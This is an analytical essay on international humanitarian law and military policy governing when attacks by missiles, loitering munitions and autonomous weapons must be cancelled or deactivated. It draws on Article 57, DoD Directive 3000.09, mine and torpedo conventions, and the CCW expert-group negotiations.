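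There is a good case that an attack lasts until impact. The violence happens at the target, so it is odd to call the attack complete when the missile has only just left its launcher. The duty to "suspend" an attack also suggests one already under way, although that could mean a pause between two artillery rounds. In its account of precautions, the ICRC says attackers should gather information up to launch and, "to the extent feasible, during the conduct of the attack". This would make little sense if nothing learned after launch could matter.

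The opposing argument is that the rule against excessive harm prohibits *launching* an attack that may be expected to cause such harm, and lawyers judge the launch by what the attacker knew or could have found out at that time. A lawful launch therefore does not become unlawful if a bus turns into the road ten seconds later. A crew that has lost control of a munition can no longer cancel the attack, so it breaks no legal duty by failing to do so.

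Both arguments are sound, and for most weapons they lead to the same result. They would conflict only if a state claimed that the duty ends at release even for weapons it still controls. The controller of a cruise missile could then see a school bus at the target for ten minutes, have a working abort button, and have no duty under Article 57(2)(b) to use it. Nothing in the article's text supports that claim. The better view is that the duty lasts until impact and requires the attacker to do whatever is still possible to cancel or suspend the attack. Lawyers who have written about long-range missiles generally look at whether the design allows an abort or a diversion, which leads to the same result.

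### What "feasible" settles

The ICRC defines feasible as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. American doctrine uses nearly the same words. Most examples turn on whether it was feasible to call off the attack, so there is usually no need to decide when an attack ends.

If the controller has a link to the missile and there is an empty field within reach, cancelling is feasible and the controller must do it. If the enemy is jamming the link, the controller must try, but has not broken the rule if the signal fails. If the missile can only come down on the original target or on a village, the controller must compare the harm each would cause, and letting it fly on may be the lawful choice. This last case assumes that the target is still a real launcher and the concern is harm to people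 nearby. A controller who knows that the target is a grain lorry is in a much worse legal position, although diverting the missile into the village would still be no better.

The weight of "military considerations" is harder to judge. Suppose an abort signal would reveal the position of the submarine that fired the missile. A commander might argue that cancelling is therefore not feasible and let the missile hit the lorry. The customary rule leaves some room for this argument because it requires "everything feasible". The treaty's sentence does not include that qualification, and a commander who lets the missile continue, knowing that the target is civilian and having the means to spare it, would be very close to attacking civilians on purpose. Danger to one's own side is a recognised reason for taking fewer precautions before an attack, when the attacker can still call it off, but it is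 a much weaker reason for completing an attack that the attacker knows is aimed at the wrong target.

### A bomb, a linked missile and an unwatched weapon

If a pilot releases an unguided bomb over a bridge and then sees a bus drive onto the bridge, the pilot has not broken Article 57(2)(b), because nothing can be done about that bomb. But the pilot must not release a second bomb that is still on the aircraft. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light, so the crew may be able to move the spot and bring the bomb down in the river. The duty continues for as long as that would work.

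Legal criticism of an attack with an unguided bomb has to concern what happened before release. In 1999 NATO aircraft over Kosovo bombed a column of refugees that their crews had mistaken for a military convoy. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that flying lower would have made the mistake less likely, though it would also have exposed the pilots to more fire from the ground. Commanders can also consider the risk of equipment failure before an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War the British air commander twice vetoed targets because a malfunctioning weapon could have caused severe damage around them.

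After launch, the rule has the most effect when the missile has a data link. If the scout's report reaches the commander, the commander believes it, and there is still time to divert the missile, the commander must order the abort. This holds whether the recognition software failed, an officer misread the map, or the launcher drove off and a lorry parked in its place.

Suppose a crew fires a missile that searches a valley and chooses its own target. A camera feed is available, but the operator has turned to other work and nobody is watching it. The missile selects a grain lorry. On the awareness reading, the duty to cancel never arises, because nothing has "become apparent" to anyone. An operator could then avoid the duty by not watching, so the other duties have to provide most of the protection.

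The ICRC places the main legal burden at activation. It holds that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the system, because a human assessment can't be counted on after that point. The user must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its use, will be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Grain lorries in a farming valley at harvest time are foreseeable, so on this view the operator may have acted unlawfully at activation, whatever happened to the camera feed later.

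The ICRC says that a technical feature such as automatic self-deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions, because that duty belongs to people. Some legal scholars disagree, arguing that the rules on precautions do not require human judgement in selecting and engaging targets. They point out that states negotiating on autonomous weapons have never agreed on such a requirement. If a machine reliably broke off attacks on civilian vehicles, these scholars would see little reason to insist on a person doing it. The disagreement matters in practice if, for example, a missile's software calculates a 40% chance that a vehicle is a launcher, and the missile attacks because the designers set the threshold at 30%. It is a stretch to say that anything became apparent to a person while the missile was in flight. But somebody chose that threshold, and a lawyer could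 examine that choice in the same way as an order to fire on weak evidence.

### Must a state have weapons that it can recall?

If the duty depends on what is feasible, and feasibility depends on equipment, a state could reduce its duty by buying missiles without communication links. Whether the law prevents this is the most disputed part of the subject. There are three possible duties: to keep watching after launch, to choose a recallable weapon when one is available, and to build or buy such weapons.

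If the ICRC is right that attackers must gather information during an attack where feasible, the law already requires them to keep watching the target to some extent. A drone that is already overhead and not needed elsewhere should keep its camera on the target, but a commander can reasonably leave a drone with a patrol under fire. Remote operators have less excuse than pilots for not keeping watch, because looking longer does not put them in danger. According to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, the meaning of "feasible" has evolved with new methods of gathering and combining information. So an operator who ignores a live picture is in a weaker legal position today than a gunner who never had one.

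The duty to choose has the clearest basis. Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The ICRC concludes that this may sometimes oblige an attacker to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that doesn't, or to use a weapon that isn't autonomous. Suppose a unit has four missiles that can be called off by data link and twenty that can't, and must attack one launcher beside a busy road and several in empty desert. Using the linked missiles in the desert and an unlinked one by the road would be hard to defend. But a link is only one way to reduce harm. If the linked missile carries a 450 kg warhead and the unlinked one 10 kg, the unlinked missile may well be the better precaution.

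The ICRC goes furthest on design, arguing that autonomous weapons "need to be designed" so that a person can monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate them in time to cancel or suspend an attack. It says weapons that don't allow this must have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that makes them stop working. The argument is attractive because it would prevent a ministry from avoiding the duty to cancel attacks by not funding the means to do so.

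Existing law probably does not contain a general duty to equip forces with weapons that can be recalled after launch. Article 57 regulates how people conduct military operations, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time, including the weapons a crew has in combat. Article 36 of the Protocol does apply to procurement, but it requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". A missile that nobody can recall passes this review because it has many ordinary uses that are lawful. A general duty would also prohibit bombs and shells that every army uses, and no state appears to accept that.

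The ICRC claims less than this. Its paper covers only weapons that select their own targets, and expressly excludes those whose autonomy lies in locking on to a predefined target. Its argument therefore doesn't cover a fire-and-forget missile aimed at a launcher that a person has chosen. In its closing list of rules for a new treaty, the ICRC calls for human intervention only "to the maximum extent feasible". It also acknowledges that states disagree about which design requirements follow from existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, again calls for a binding treaty with some rules that go beyond existing law. This doesn't prove that the design duty is missing today, since a treaty can also spell out what the law already implies. But a state that wanted to resist the duty could cite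 these points.

Existing law could require a means of intervention in one situation. The law prohibits weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective. If tests showed that an autonomous weapon could tell launchers from lorries only when a person checked each target, the weapon would be unlawful without a working link to that person, and the state would have to fit one or give the weapon up. This reasoning depends on how the particular weapon performs, so it does not support a rule that every missile must have a link.

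### How the duty differs from the stop clauses

| | Stop clauses | Duty to cancel or suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a system shows unintended behaviour | the target proves unlawful or the expected civilian harm excessive |
| Who acts | institutions that design and field systems | whoever can still stop the attack |
| What it requires | having an ability to stop | using whatever ability exists |
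| Weapons covered | those with AI | all |
| Legal force | none between states | binding by treaty or custom |

The stop clauses do not cover the refugee column in the earlier example, but Article 57(2)(b) requires the attack to stop once somebody realises that the lorries are carrying refugees. The rule depends on what people learn about the target, so it applies even when the machine works flawlessly.

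Conversely, a missile sent against one rocket launcher might lock on to another half a kilometre away, with no civilians near either. The engineers should want to know about this unintended behaviour, but the second launcher is also a lawful target, so the crew has no reason under the law of war to abort.

The two sets of rules also affect each other. If a ministry follows its stop clause by fitting its missiles with a data link and camera, it becomes feasible for crews to cancel attacks that they could previously only watch. The law then obliges them to use the link when they learn that a target is civilian. A ministry that buys a cheaper missile without the link has a smaller duty after launch, but its crews must be correspondingly more careful before they fire because they cannot cancel the attack afterwards.

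## What does stopping mean for a loitering munition?

The two drones circling the valley fit the stop clauses better than any other equipment in the grain-lorry example. A loitering munition may stay in the air for half an hour or more before it attacks, which is long enough for a scout to report, a commander to weigh the report and an operator to act on it. Nobody can steer a shell, and a short-range missile usually arrives before anyone can react.

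A ministry would also struggle to argue that its clause excludes loitering munitions. On the narrow reading, holding back the next round is enough for a missile, but it doesn't stop a drone that is already overhead and may not have a target for another half hour. The drone also carries sensors, a computer and often recognition software, so it can show "unintended behaviour" in a way that a shell can't.

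The argument that loitering munitions are ammunition still has some merit. Armies keep them in launch tubes and expect to lose every one they use, and the US Army bought its first Switchblades as miniature missiles. Once the drone begins its final dive, it is in effect a slow missile. One could reasonably treat it as a deployed system while it circles and as a round of ammunition once it dives, but none of the three texts makes that distinction.

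### Harpy, Harop and Switchblade

Some loitering munitions let an operator intervene much more than others. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar emissions and dives on their source without an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Its users control it by choosing where and when to launch it and what to program beforehand.

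The AI texts may not cover the Harpy, because following a radar beam to its source doesn't take AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes the Harpy with older weapons that have simple tracking functions and behave predictably. The trigger is also a problem, because a Harpy that dives on a civilian airport's radar is doing what its designers built it to do.

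The Harop, also made by Israel Aerospace Industries, adds a camera and a data link. The company markets it as a weapon under a person's control and says the operator can break off an attack and return the drone to circling. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises a similar "wave-off" function that lets the operator cancel an attack and then commit the drone to the same target or another one.

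These are sellers' descriptions, so they are weak evidence of how late in a dive a wave-off still works, or whether it works under jamming. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, and their operators gave up control only at the final dive. If so, a wave-off can stop an attack only before the dive or very early in it.

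### Forty minutes of circling and a ten-second dive

Suppose a loitering munition can circle for 40 minutes, then dives at its target from 600 m away at 60 m/s, which takes 10 seconds. The dive is about 0.4% of the total flight time, so if a stop order came at a random moment, the munition would almost always still be circling.

The timing of a stop order depends on what prompts it, though. The scout's report concerns the software's labels in general and could arrive at any minute. But an operator who relies on the screen may not learn that the drone has picked the wrong vehicle until the drone turns towards it. A drone that pulls out of a steep dive at three times the force of gravity needs about 120 m to level off, so the order must reach it at least two seconds before impact. If the operator takes four seconds to recognise the lorry and decide, and one more to send the command, the order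 will work only if something looks wrong within the first three seconds of the dive.

The flight-time condition for aborting a missile therefore also applies to the dive. Unlike a missile crew, a drone crew can keep the weapon circling until somebody has checked the target. The most useful stopping measure for a loitering munition is often a rule about when the dive may begin.

A stop order can also have several different effects, and the time left determines which of them are available.

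| When the order arrives | Break off the target | Return to circling | Fly home | Self-destruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 of circling | no target yet | already circling | yes | yes |
| Minute 38 of circling | yes, if it has one | yes, for two minutes | no, too little battery | yes |
| Second 2 of the dive | yes | if the battery allows | if the battery allows | yes, with fragments over the road |
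| Second 9 of the dive | no | no | no | perhaps, 60 m from the lorry |

The first option the crew loses is flying the drone home. If the drone has 40 minutes of endurance, cruises at 30 m/s and is 15 km from the crew, the return takes a little over eight minutes, so they have to turn it back before minute 32. Even if it returns, many small types have no landing gear, and somebody has to approach an armed munition and make it safe.

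If the drone leaves its target and returns to circling, it has disengaged in the gunner's sense, but the faulty software is still running, and the next vehicle it picks may also be carrying grain. The operator could instead switch off target recognition and search by eye. U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, allows for such partial measures by requiring clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". Self-destruction deactivates the whole drone permanently, but it destroys a weapon that a person could have flown safely by hand, and it needs clear ground underneath.

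The commander with the grain lorries would therefore do better to name the intended effect than to say "stop it". "Return to circling, recognition off" and "destroy the drone over the river" would both stop the attack, but each is wrong in some circumstances. The first leaves an armed drone in the air with its battery running down.

### When the link fails

Each of these orders needs a working link, and the link is most likely to fail in the dive. A jammer blocks a command by sending a stronger signal to the drone's receiver, and both signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. If the operator is 10 km away and a jammer of equal power is beside the target, the jamming is 25 times as strong as the command when the drone is 2 km from the jammer, and 2,500 times as strong at 200 m. Directional antennas and frequency-hopping radios change these figures a lot, but the jamming still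 gets stronger relative to the command as the drone approaches. The drone also drops behind trees and buildings as it descends, which can cut the signal without any enemy action.

The drone sends its video the other way, to a receiver far from that jammer, so an operator could still see a school bus on the screen after losing the ability to turn the drone away from it.

Onboard terminal guidance, in which a computer on the drone steers the last stretch of the flight, is the main way to counter jamming. In the simpler version, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks that patch of the image until impact. In the more ambitious version, a trained recogniser finds a vehicle of the right kind by itself, which may not be the one the operator had in mind. Neither version needs a link once it has started. In both, the operator can no longer call off the attack, and in the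 second the software also chooses the target.

The onboard guidance that lets a munition attack despite jamming thus also lets it attack when a stop order cannot reach it. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks, argued in April 2026 that cut or jammed communications are the strongest operational case for autonomy. It added that the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is also highest in those conditions, because nobody can recall the weapon. It bases this on how AI fails outside its training conditions and gives no count of wrongful strikes. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out what happens to a drone without terminal guidance. A drone that loses its link 200 m above a village street and cannot steer itself will come down somewhere in the village. If its operator had correctly marked a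 rocket launcher as the target, onboard guidance would make the outcome safer.

Armies can also protect the link. Both sides in Ukraine use large numbers of small attack drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them, and a radio jammer cannot interrupt a signal inside the fibre. The operator keeps the video feed and the controls until impact, unless the fibre snaps. The spool adds weight and limits range, and the fibre can tangle if the drone circles for long, so fibre suits a direct flight better than a long loiter.

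### What the evidence from the field supports

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. The operation combined a human choice of target with onboard guidance. Just Security reports that operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact without a command. The strikes are not in dispute, but it is much harder to establish how many drones completed their attacks without a link to an operator. Footage of a drone hitting an aircraft does not show whether it still had one.

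Russia's V2U would go further. Ukrainian intelligence described this loitering munition, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. That description comes from Russia's opponent in the war. Taking apart a captured drone can show that it carries the necessary computer and software, but not that a Russian crew let the software choose the target in a given attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also hedge, writing that Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, "reportedly" includes AI-based targeting.

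The same gap between capability and use appears in an older case. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that an operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

Makers' claims sometimes suggest more human control. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone finds a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the Altius could operate autonomously but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon. This limit on autonomy depends on system settings and procedures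 as well as hardware, and an army could loosen the procedures between missions.

The best-known study of loitering munitions predates most of this. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examines the development, testing and use of these weapons since the 1980s, and *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) documents a worldwide sample of 24 types. According to Royal Holloway's *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions*, their main finding about practice at the time was that, with most existing types, a person authorised strikes against targets the system had designated. In a post on an ICRC blog, Bode and Watts argued that the weapons nonetheless set problematic precedents for human control and called for legally binding rules.

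Their finding concerns the power to start an attack, not the power to stop one. An operator asked to approve a target the software proposes can refuse it. Whether the same operator can withdraw approval five seconds later depends on the link to the munition and on how its dive is designed.

Later texts describe the same usual practice but are less sure it will last. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes loitering munitions as usually operated with human approval but apparently able to use force without it. It cites Bode and Watts, so it is not independent confirmation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that the same munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. In that case, a commander can no longer tell from the type of munition whether a stop order will work, because that depends on the mode the crew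 selected.

### Continue, abort or return

Designers have to decide in advance what a loitering munition does when it loses its signal, as they do with a missile. Both can fly on or end their flight, but a loitering munition that is still circling can also turn back.

If the default is to continue, the drone will probably hit the launcher its operator marked, but it will also hit a lorry it was pointed at by mistake. If the default is to abort, the drone crashes or destroys itself wherever it is, which may be above houses. If the default is to return, the drone needs to know where it is, and an enemy who jams the data link can often jam satellite navigation too. A drone that flies straight back can also lead the enemy to the people who launched it.

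The delay before the default takes effect matters as much as the default. Radio links often drop out for a second or two, so an abort that triggers at once would waste many drones. A 30-second delay would work while the drone circles. But if the link drops at the start of a ten-second dive, the drone would hit 20 seconds before the timer expires, so the abort default would have the same effect as a default to continue.

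It makes more sense for the default to depend on whether a target has been approved. A drone with no approved target could circle for a few minutes while it tries to regain contact, then fly home or to a safe place to crash. A drone with an approved target could continue, but only for a short time after the approval, because a launcher driving at 20 m/s moves 1.2 km in a minute and the software might find a different vehicle at the old position. A ministry that sets such a time limit will miss some real launchers but make fewer strikes based on old information. That seems worthwhile in a valley with farm traffic, but not in empty desert.

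### What Directive 3000.09 requires when communications fail

American policy had an explicit lost-link rule for ten years. The 2012 version of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". Without a link, such a weapon could finish attacking a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but it was not allowed to select and engage new ones. The rule did not require the weapon to return or destroy itself.

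The rule covered weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" and was plainly written for weapons such as a missile carried by a drone. Its purpose suggests that it also covered loitering munitions, since a drone that loses contact with its operator raises the same worry whether it fires a missile or is itself the munition. A strict reader could still have said that the rule did not apply, because a loitering munition is both platform and munition, with no separate platform for the weapon to be on.

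The directive's earlier version prohibited drones that start choosing their own targets when the signal drops, at least under the ordinary approval route. The 2023 version, which replaced it, has no separate rule on lost links, but its definitions keep part of the old protection. Such a drone does not count as purely semi-autonomous, so it has to go through the senior review unless one of the directive's exceptions applies.

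In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, identifies two other changes that are relevant to a drone out of contact. The old rule on ending engagements limited only their duration, while the new one also limits the area, and Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the required measures now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons keep within such limits, rather than "ensure" it, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

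Suppose the operator in the valley approves an attack on a launcher at minute 20 and the link fails at minute 21. The commander has allowed 40 minutes and a box five kilometres wide. Under the 2023 rules, losing the link does not in itself require the drone to stop. It may attack the launcher until minute 40 if it stays inside the box. After that, or outside the box, it must break off, as a missile without a link must. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the policy as a whole does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement.

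The directive requires tests in realistic conditions against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which would include jamming the link. A programme that had only flown its drone with a clear signal would not meet this requirement.

It is less clear what the drone may attack if the approved targets have moved. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive allows an operator to select "a discrete group of potential targets", but a general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. The software probably can't distinguish the scattered tanks from others of the same model, so in practice it would be attacking the class, even though each scattered tank arguably still belongs to the group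 the commander approved. With a working link, the drones could send back pictures and wait for an answer. Without one, whoever wrote the default has to settle the question in advance, and breaking off fits the directive's definition better.

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was in early September, so a newer edition may have replaced the 2023 wording.

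### One operator and many munitions

So far each drone has had an operator's full attention. Anduril describes its software as letting one person command "teams of low-cost autonomous systems", and that person is less able to stop each drone as the team grows. ARI proposes that US law guarantee a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack, with exclusions for time-critical defensive systems and waivers for commanders. If six drones dive together for ten seconds, one operator could give five seconds each to only two of them, and the other four would go unchecked. Five seconds is also barely enough to see that a vehicle is a lorry, and far too short to ask a scout about it.

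With a single command that stops every drone, no drone has to wait its turn to be stopped. This is the right command when the fault is in the recognition software, because all the drones carry the same software and will probably make the same mistake. But it also calls off the attacks on real launchers. If twenty drones go back to circling at once, they also need separate heights and enough battery to stay up until somebody has decided what to do with each one.

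The command also has to reach every drone. If each of twenty drones has a 95% chance of receiving it, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Repeating the command helps when the failures are independent, but drones in the same jammed valley tend to lose contact together. If drones acknowledge the order, the operator can see which ones may still be attacking. Drones that relay messages to each other can pass the order to those behind a hill, but they would spread a forged order just as quickly.

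The clauses also become harder to apply. If a state counts a team of twenty drones as one "deployed system", it could claim to have disengaged the system when nineteen have stopped. If each drone counts as a system, the state has failed to disengage one of them. The second reading fits the clause's purpose better, since the remaining drone has the same fault and a full warhead.

When drones coordinate, the software that assigns targets may respond to a cancelled attack by giving the same target to the next available drone. An operator could wave one drone off a grain lorry, and another could dive on it a minute later. The stop order therefore has to remove the lorry from the shared target list, and any drone that has lost contact will still be using the old list.

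## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons said about deactivation?

Russia and China have not joined any of the three stop clauses, but both take part in UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems. States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept.

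In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. For 2024 to 2026 they asked the group to agree on elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", so delegates could negotiate wording without first settling whether it would be a binding treaty or a purely political document. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" at the group's second session of 2024 and kept revising it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version of 26 November 2024 and revisions in March, May and September 2025.

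*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, covers deactivation in Part III, paragraph 7(D). Under that paragraph, states "should ensure" that weapons able to identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. This is one of five measures for keeping human judgement and control over such weapons. The others concern the chain of command, limits on each operation, changes to the mission, and the area and type of target.

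This clause is broader in one respect than the American, NATO and Declaration texts. It doesn't depend on unintended behaviour, so it also covers drones that an officer sends against a refugee column by mistake. The draft also takes time into account, which the other three clauses do not.

### What "and/or" allows

Suppose the two drones circling the valley choose their own targets. One has a radio receiver but no self-destruct device, and the other has no receiver but blows itself up after 40 minutes. At minute 10, the scout reports that the software is marking grain lorries as launchers. The operator calls off the drone with the receiver, but nobody can stop the other, which can go on attacking lorries for another half an hour. Both drones comply with paragraph 7(D), which lets a state choose either deactivation or a built-in mechanism.

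A requirement worded with "and/or" is no stricter than one worded with "or". A state may fit both safeguards, but fitting one is enough to meet the clause.

The words "in a timely manner" also apply only to deactivation. The draft sets no time limit for the built-in mechanisms, so a drone that destroys itself after six hours would comply even if the commander expected the operation to last 40 minutes. The draft does not require a person to deactivate the weapon either, so a state could argue that a weapon that switches itself off under a programmed rule "can be deactivated".

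There are good reasons to allow either a human command or a built-in rule for stopping a weapon. When deep water, jamming or a flight of a few seconds rules out a command, only a built-in rule could stop the weapon. Requiring a human switch on every weapon would also prohibit some defensive systems that few governments would give up.

A human command can correct a mistake that the weapon can't detect, such as mislabelling a lorry, whereas a self-destruct timer limits how long the mistake can continue and leaves less unexploded material behind. The ICRC's 2025 paper on autonomous weapons accepts a built-in mechanism only for weapons that a person can't deactivate in time. The December draft treats the two safeguards as interchangeable, which is hard to defend for a drone that could easily carry a receiver.

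Other parts of the draft narrow the gap. One paragraph prohibits using these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. Another calls on states to limit the duration and area of an operation, the types of target, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. A limit on engagements can stop a weapon without a signal. If an autonomous launcher carries 20 missiles and needs new authorization after firing three, faulty software can cause at most three wrongful strikes before a person looks at the results.

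### Rules for mines and torpedoes

The terms for the built-in mechanisms come from older law on munitions that soldiers have already released. The Convention's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, defines all three. A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition. A self-neutralization mechanism automatically makes it inoperable, for example by locking the fuze, but leaves the explosive in place. Self-deactivation makes the munition inoperable by irreversibly exhausting a part it needs, such as a battery.

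None of the three involves a human decision. A drone that blows up on an operator's command has not self-destructed in this sense, although engineers often use the word that way. "Deactivate" is even easier to misread, because in the AI texts it suggests a person switching off a system, while in the mines protocol a "self-deactivating" munition may have a flat battery.

The December draft doesn't define the terms, so a state would probably turn to the mines protocol of the same Convention. Under that protocol's approach, some weapons would satisfy paragraph 7(D) without being designed to. Many guided missiles run on single-use batteries that run out within minutes. If the fuze needs that battery, a missile that lands without exploding has deactivated itself. A drone with a rechargeable battery is less clear, because somebody who finds it could recharge it, so the battery's exhaustion is not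 irreversible.

The mine rules also cover a much longer period than an air attack lasts. A state may not scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery unless at least 90% of them destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after a month and up to ten after four months. This protects a farmer who returns to the field in spring, but it would not protect a lorry driver in the valley on the day of an air attack.

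Rules of this kind go back to the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, which also forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark. Torpedoes then ran more or less straight, and the danger was that one that missed would float about until a passing ship struck it. The rule therefore applies only after a torpedo has missed. If a crew fires at a hospital ship that they have mistaken for a cruiser, the rule does not require that anyone be able to stop the torpedo before it hits.

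The rule can be read two ways when a homing torpedo misses the cruiser it was fired at, turns, and locks on to a ferry. If the "mark" is the ship the crew chose, the torpedo should have become harmless after missing the cruiser. If the mark is whatever the torpedo is currently chasing, it hasn't missed yet. The first reading is closer to the purpose of the rule, and it would require a homing weapon to become harmless when it loses its original target.

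The same convention's rule on drifting mines is closer to a modern lost-link setting. Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The period begins when control is lost, as it does for a drone that waits a set time for a signal and then ends its flight. Someone drafting a precise clause for autonomous weapons could copy that structure and choose a shorter time.

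### The ICRC in 2021 and China in 2022

One of two earlier proposals that put more weight on people came from the ICRC, which asked states in May 2021 to adopt binding rules. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and regulate the rest. For the weapons that remained lawful, the ICRC wanted effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. It joined these with "and", so a timer on a weapon that nobody could supervise would not have been enough.

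China's 2022 working paper to the expert group divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have five characteristics: a lethal payload, no human intervention throughout the task, no way to terminate the operation once it has begun, indiscriminate killing, and an ability to learn that takes the weapon beyond what people expected. On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, although the third is often quoted as if China wanted to ban every weapon that nobody can stop. Nobody can stop the drone without a receiver, but its maker would say that it attacks only launchers and learns nothing in flight, so it would not be unacceptable under China's criteria.

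The same Chinese paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. The drone without a receiver doesn't meet that description either, so it falls between the two categories, as do most of the weapons governments disagree about. The ICRC's 2021 proposal covers the drone, because its requirement of timely intervention applies to every autonomous weapon the ICRC would still allow.

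### How states tried to rewrite the clause

The chair's draft final report, circulated on 7 July 2026, sets out measures on human control in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group's last session, describes one measure as the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon and urges states to keep it. The ICRC asked states to keep all four measures, 36(a) to (d), at their current level of detail. On 11 August the chair offered alternative wording that moved the deactivation clause to 38(d).

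Delegates debated that wording in the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives their speeches in a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so individual words may be wrong, and the UN does not treat it as an official record. The Emirati delegate supported 38(d) and said it would ensure that weapons can be "deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner". She called it an important operational guarantee in case a system departs from its task or from the law.

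Neither that description nor the one from Human Rights Watch mentions built-in mechanisms. If both are complete, the chair had removed the "and/or", which had given a weapon that no one can stop its easiest way to comply. The ICRC delegate read the clause as applying to users. She pointed out that because it already contained the word "can", it required only that a user be able to deactivate the weapon, not that the user always do so. She considered the measures a minimum that states could not make optional.

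China objected to 38(d) because some small weapons deactivate automatically once they lose contact. The objection makes most sense if the new wording called for more than automatic deactivation. China proposed instead that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" when states develop these weapons. The state developing the weapon would presumably decide what was needed. This differs greatly from the 2022 paper, in which people could suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

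The United States objected to "in a timely manner", because the law of war does not set abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed replacement wording based on the mines protocol's rule for remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines. States would take measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralize or deactivate a weapon once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". For a mine, that moment comes when the army it was blocking has gone. The test fits the grain lorries poorly, because at minute 10 there are still launchers in the valley and the drones are still hunting for them. A commander could say that the drones still serve their purpose while they attack the wrong vehicles.

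The American delegate addressed that problem in a separate measure, which the other proposals lacked. States would take feasible measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, as necessary under the rules on attacks. This is close to the duty to call off an attack in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, and it covers a wrong target whatever caused the mistake. Separating the two measures was an improvement, since clauses about leftover weapons and attacks in progress need different triggers.

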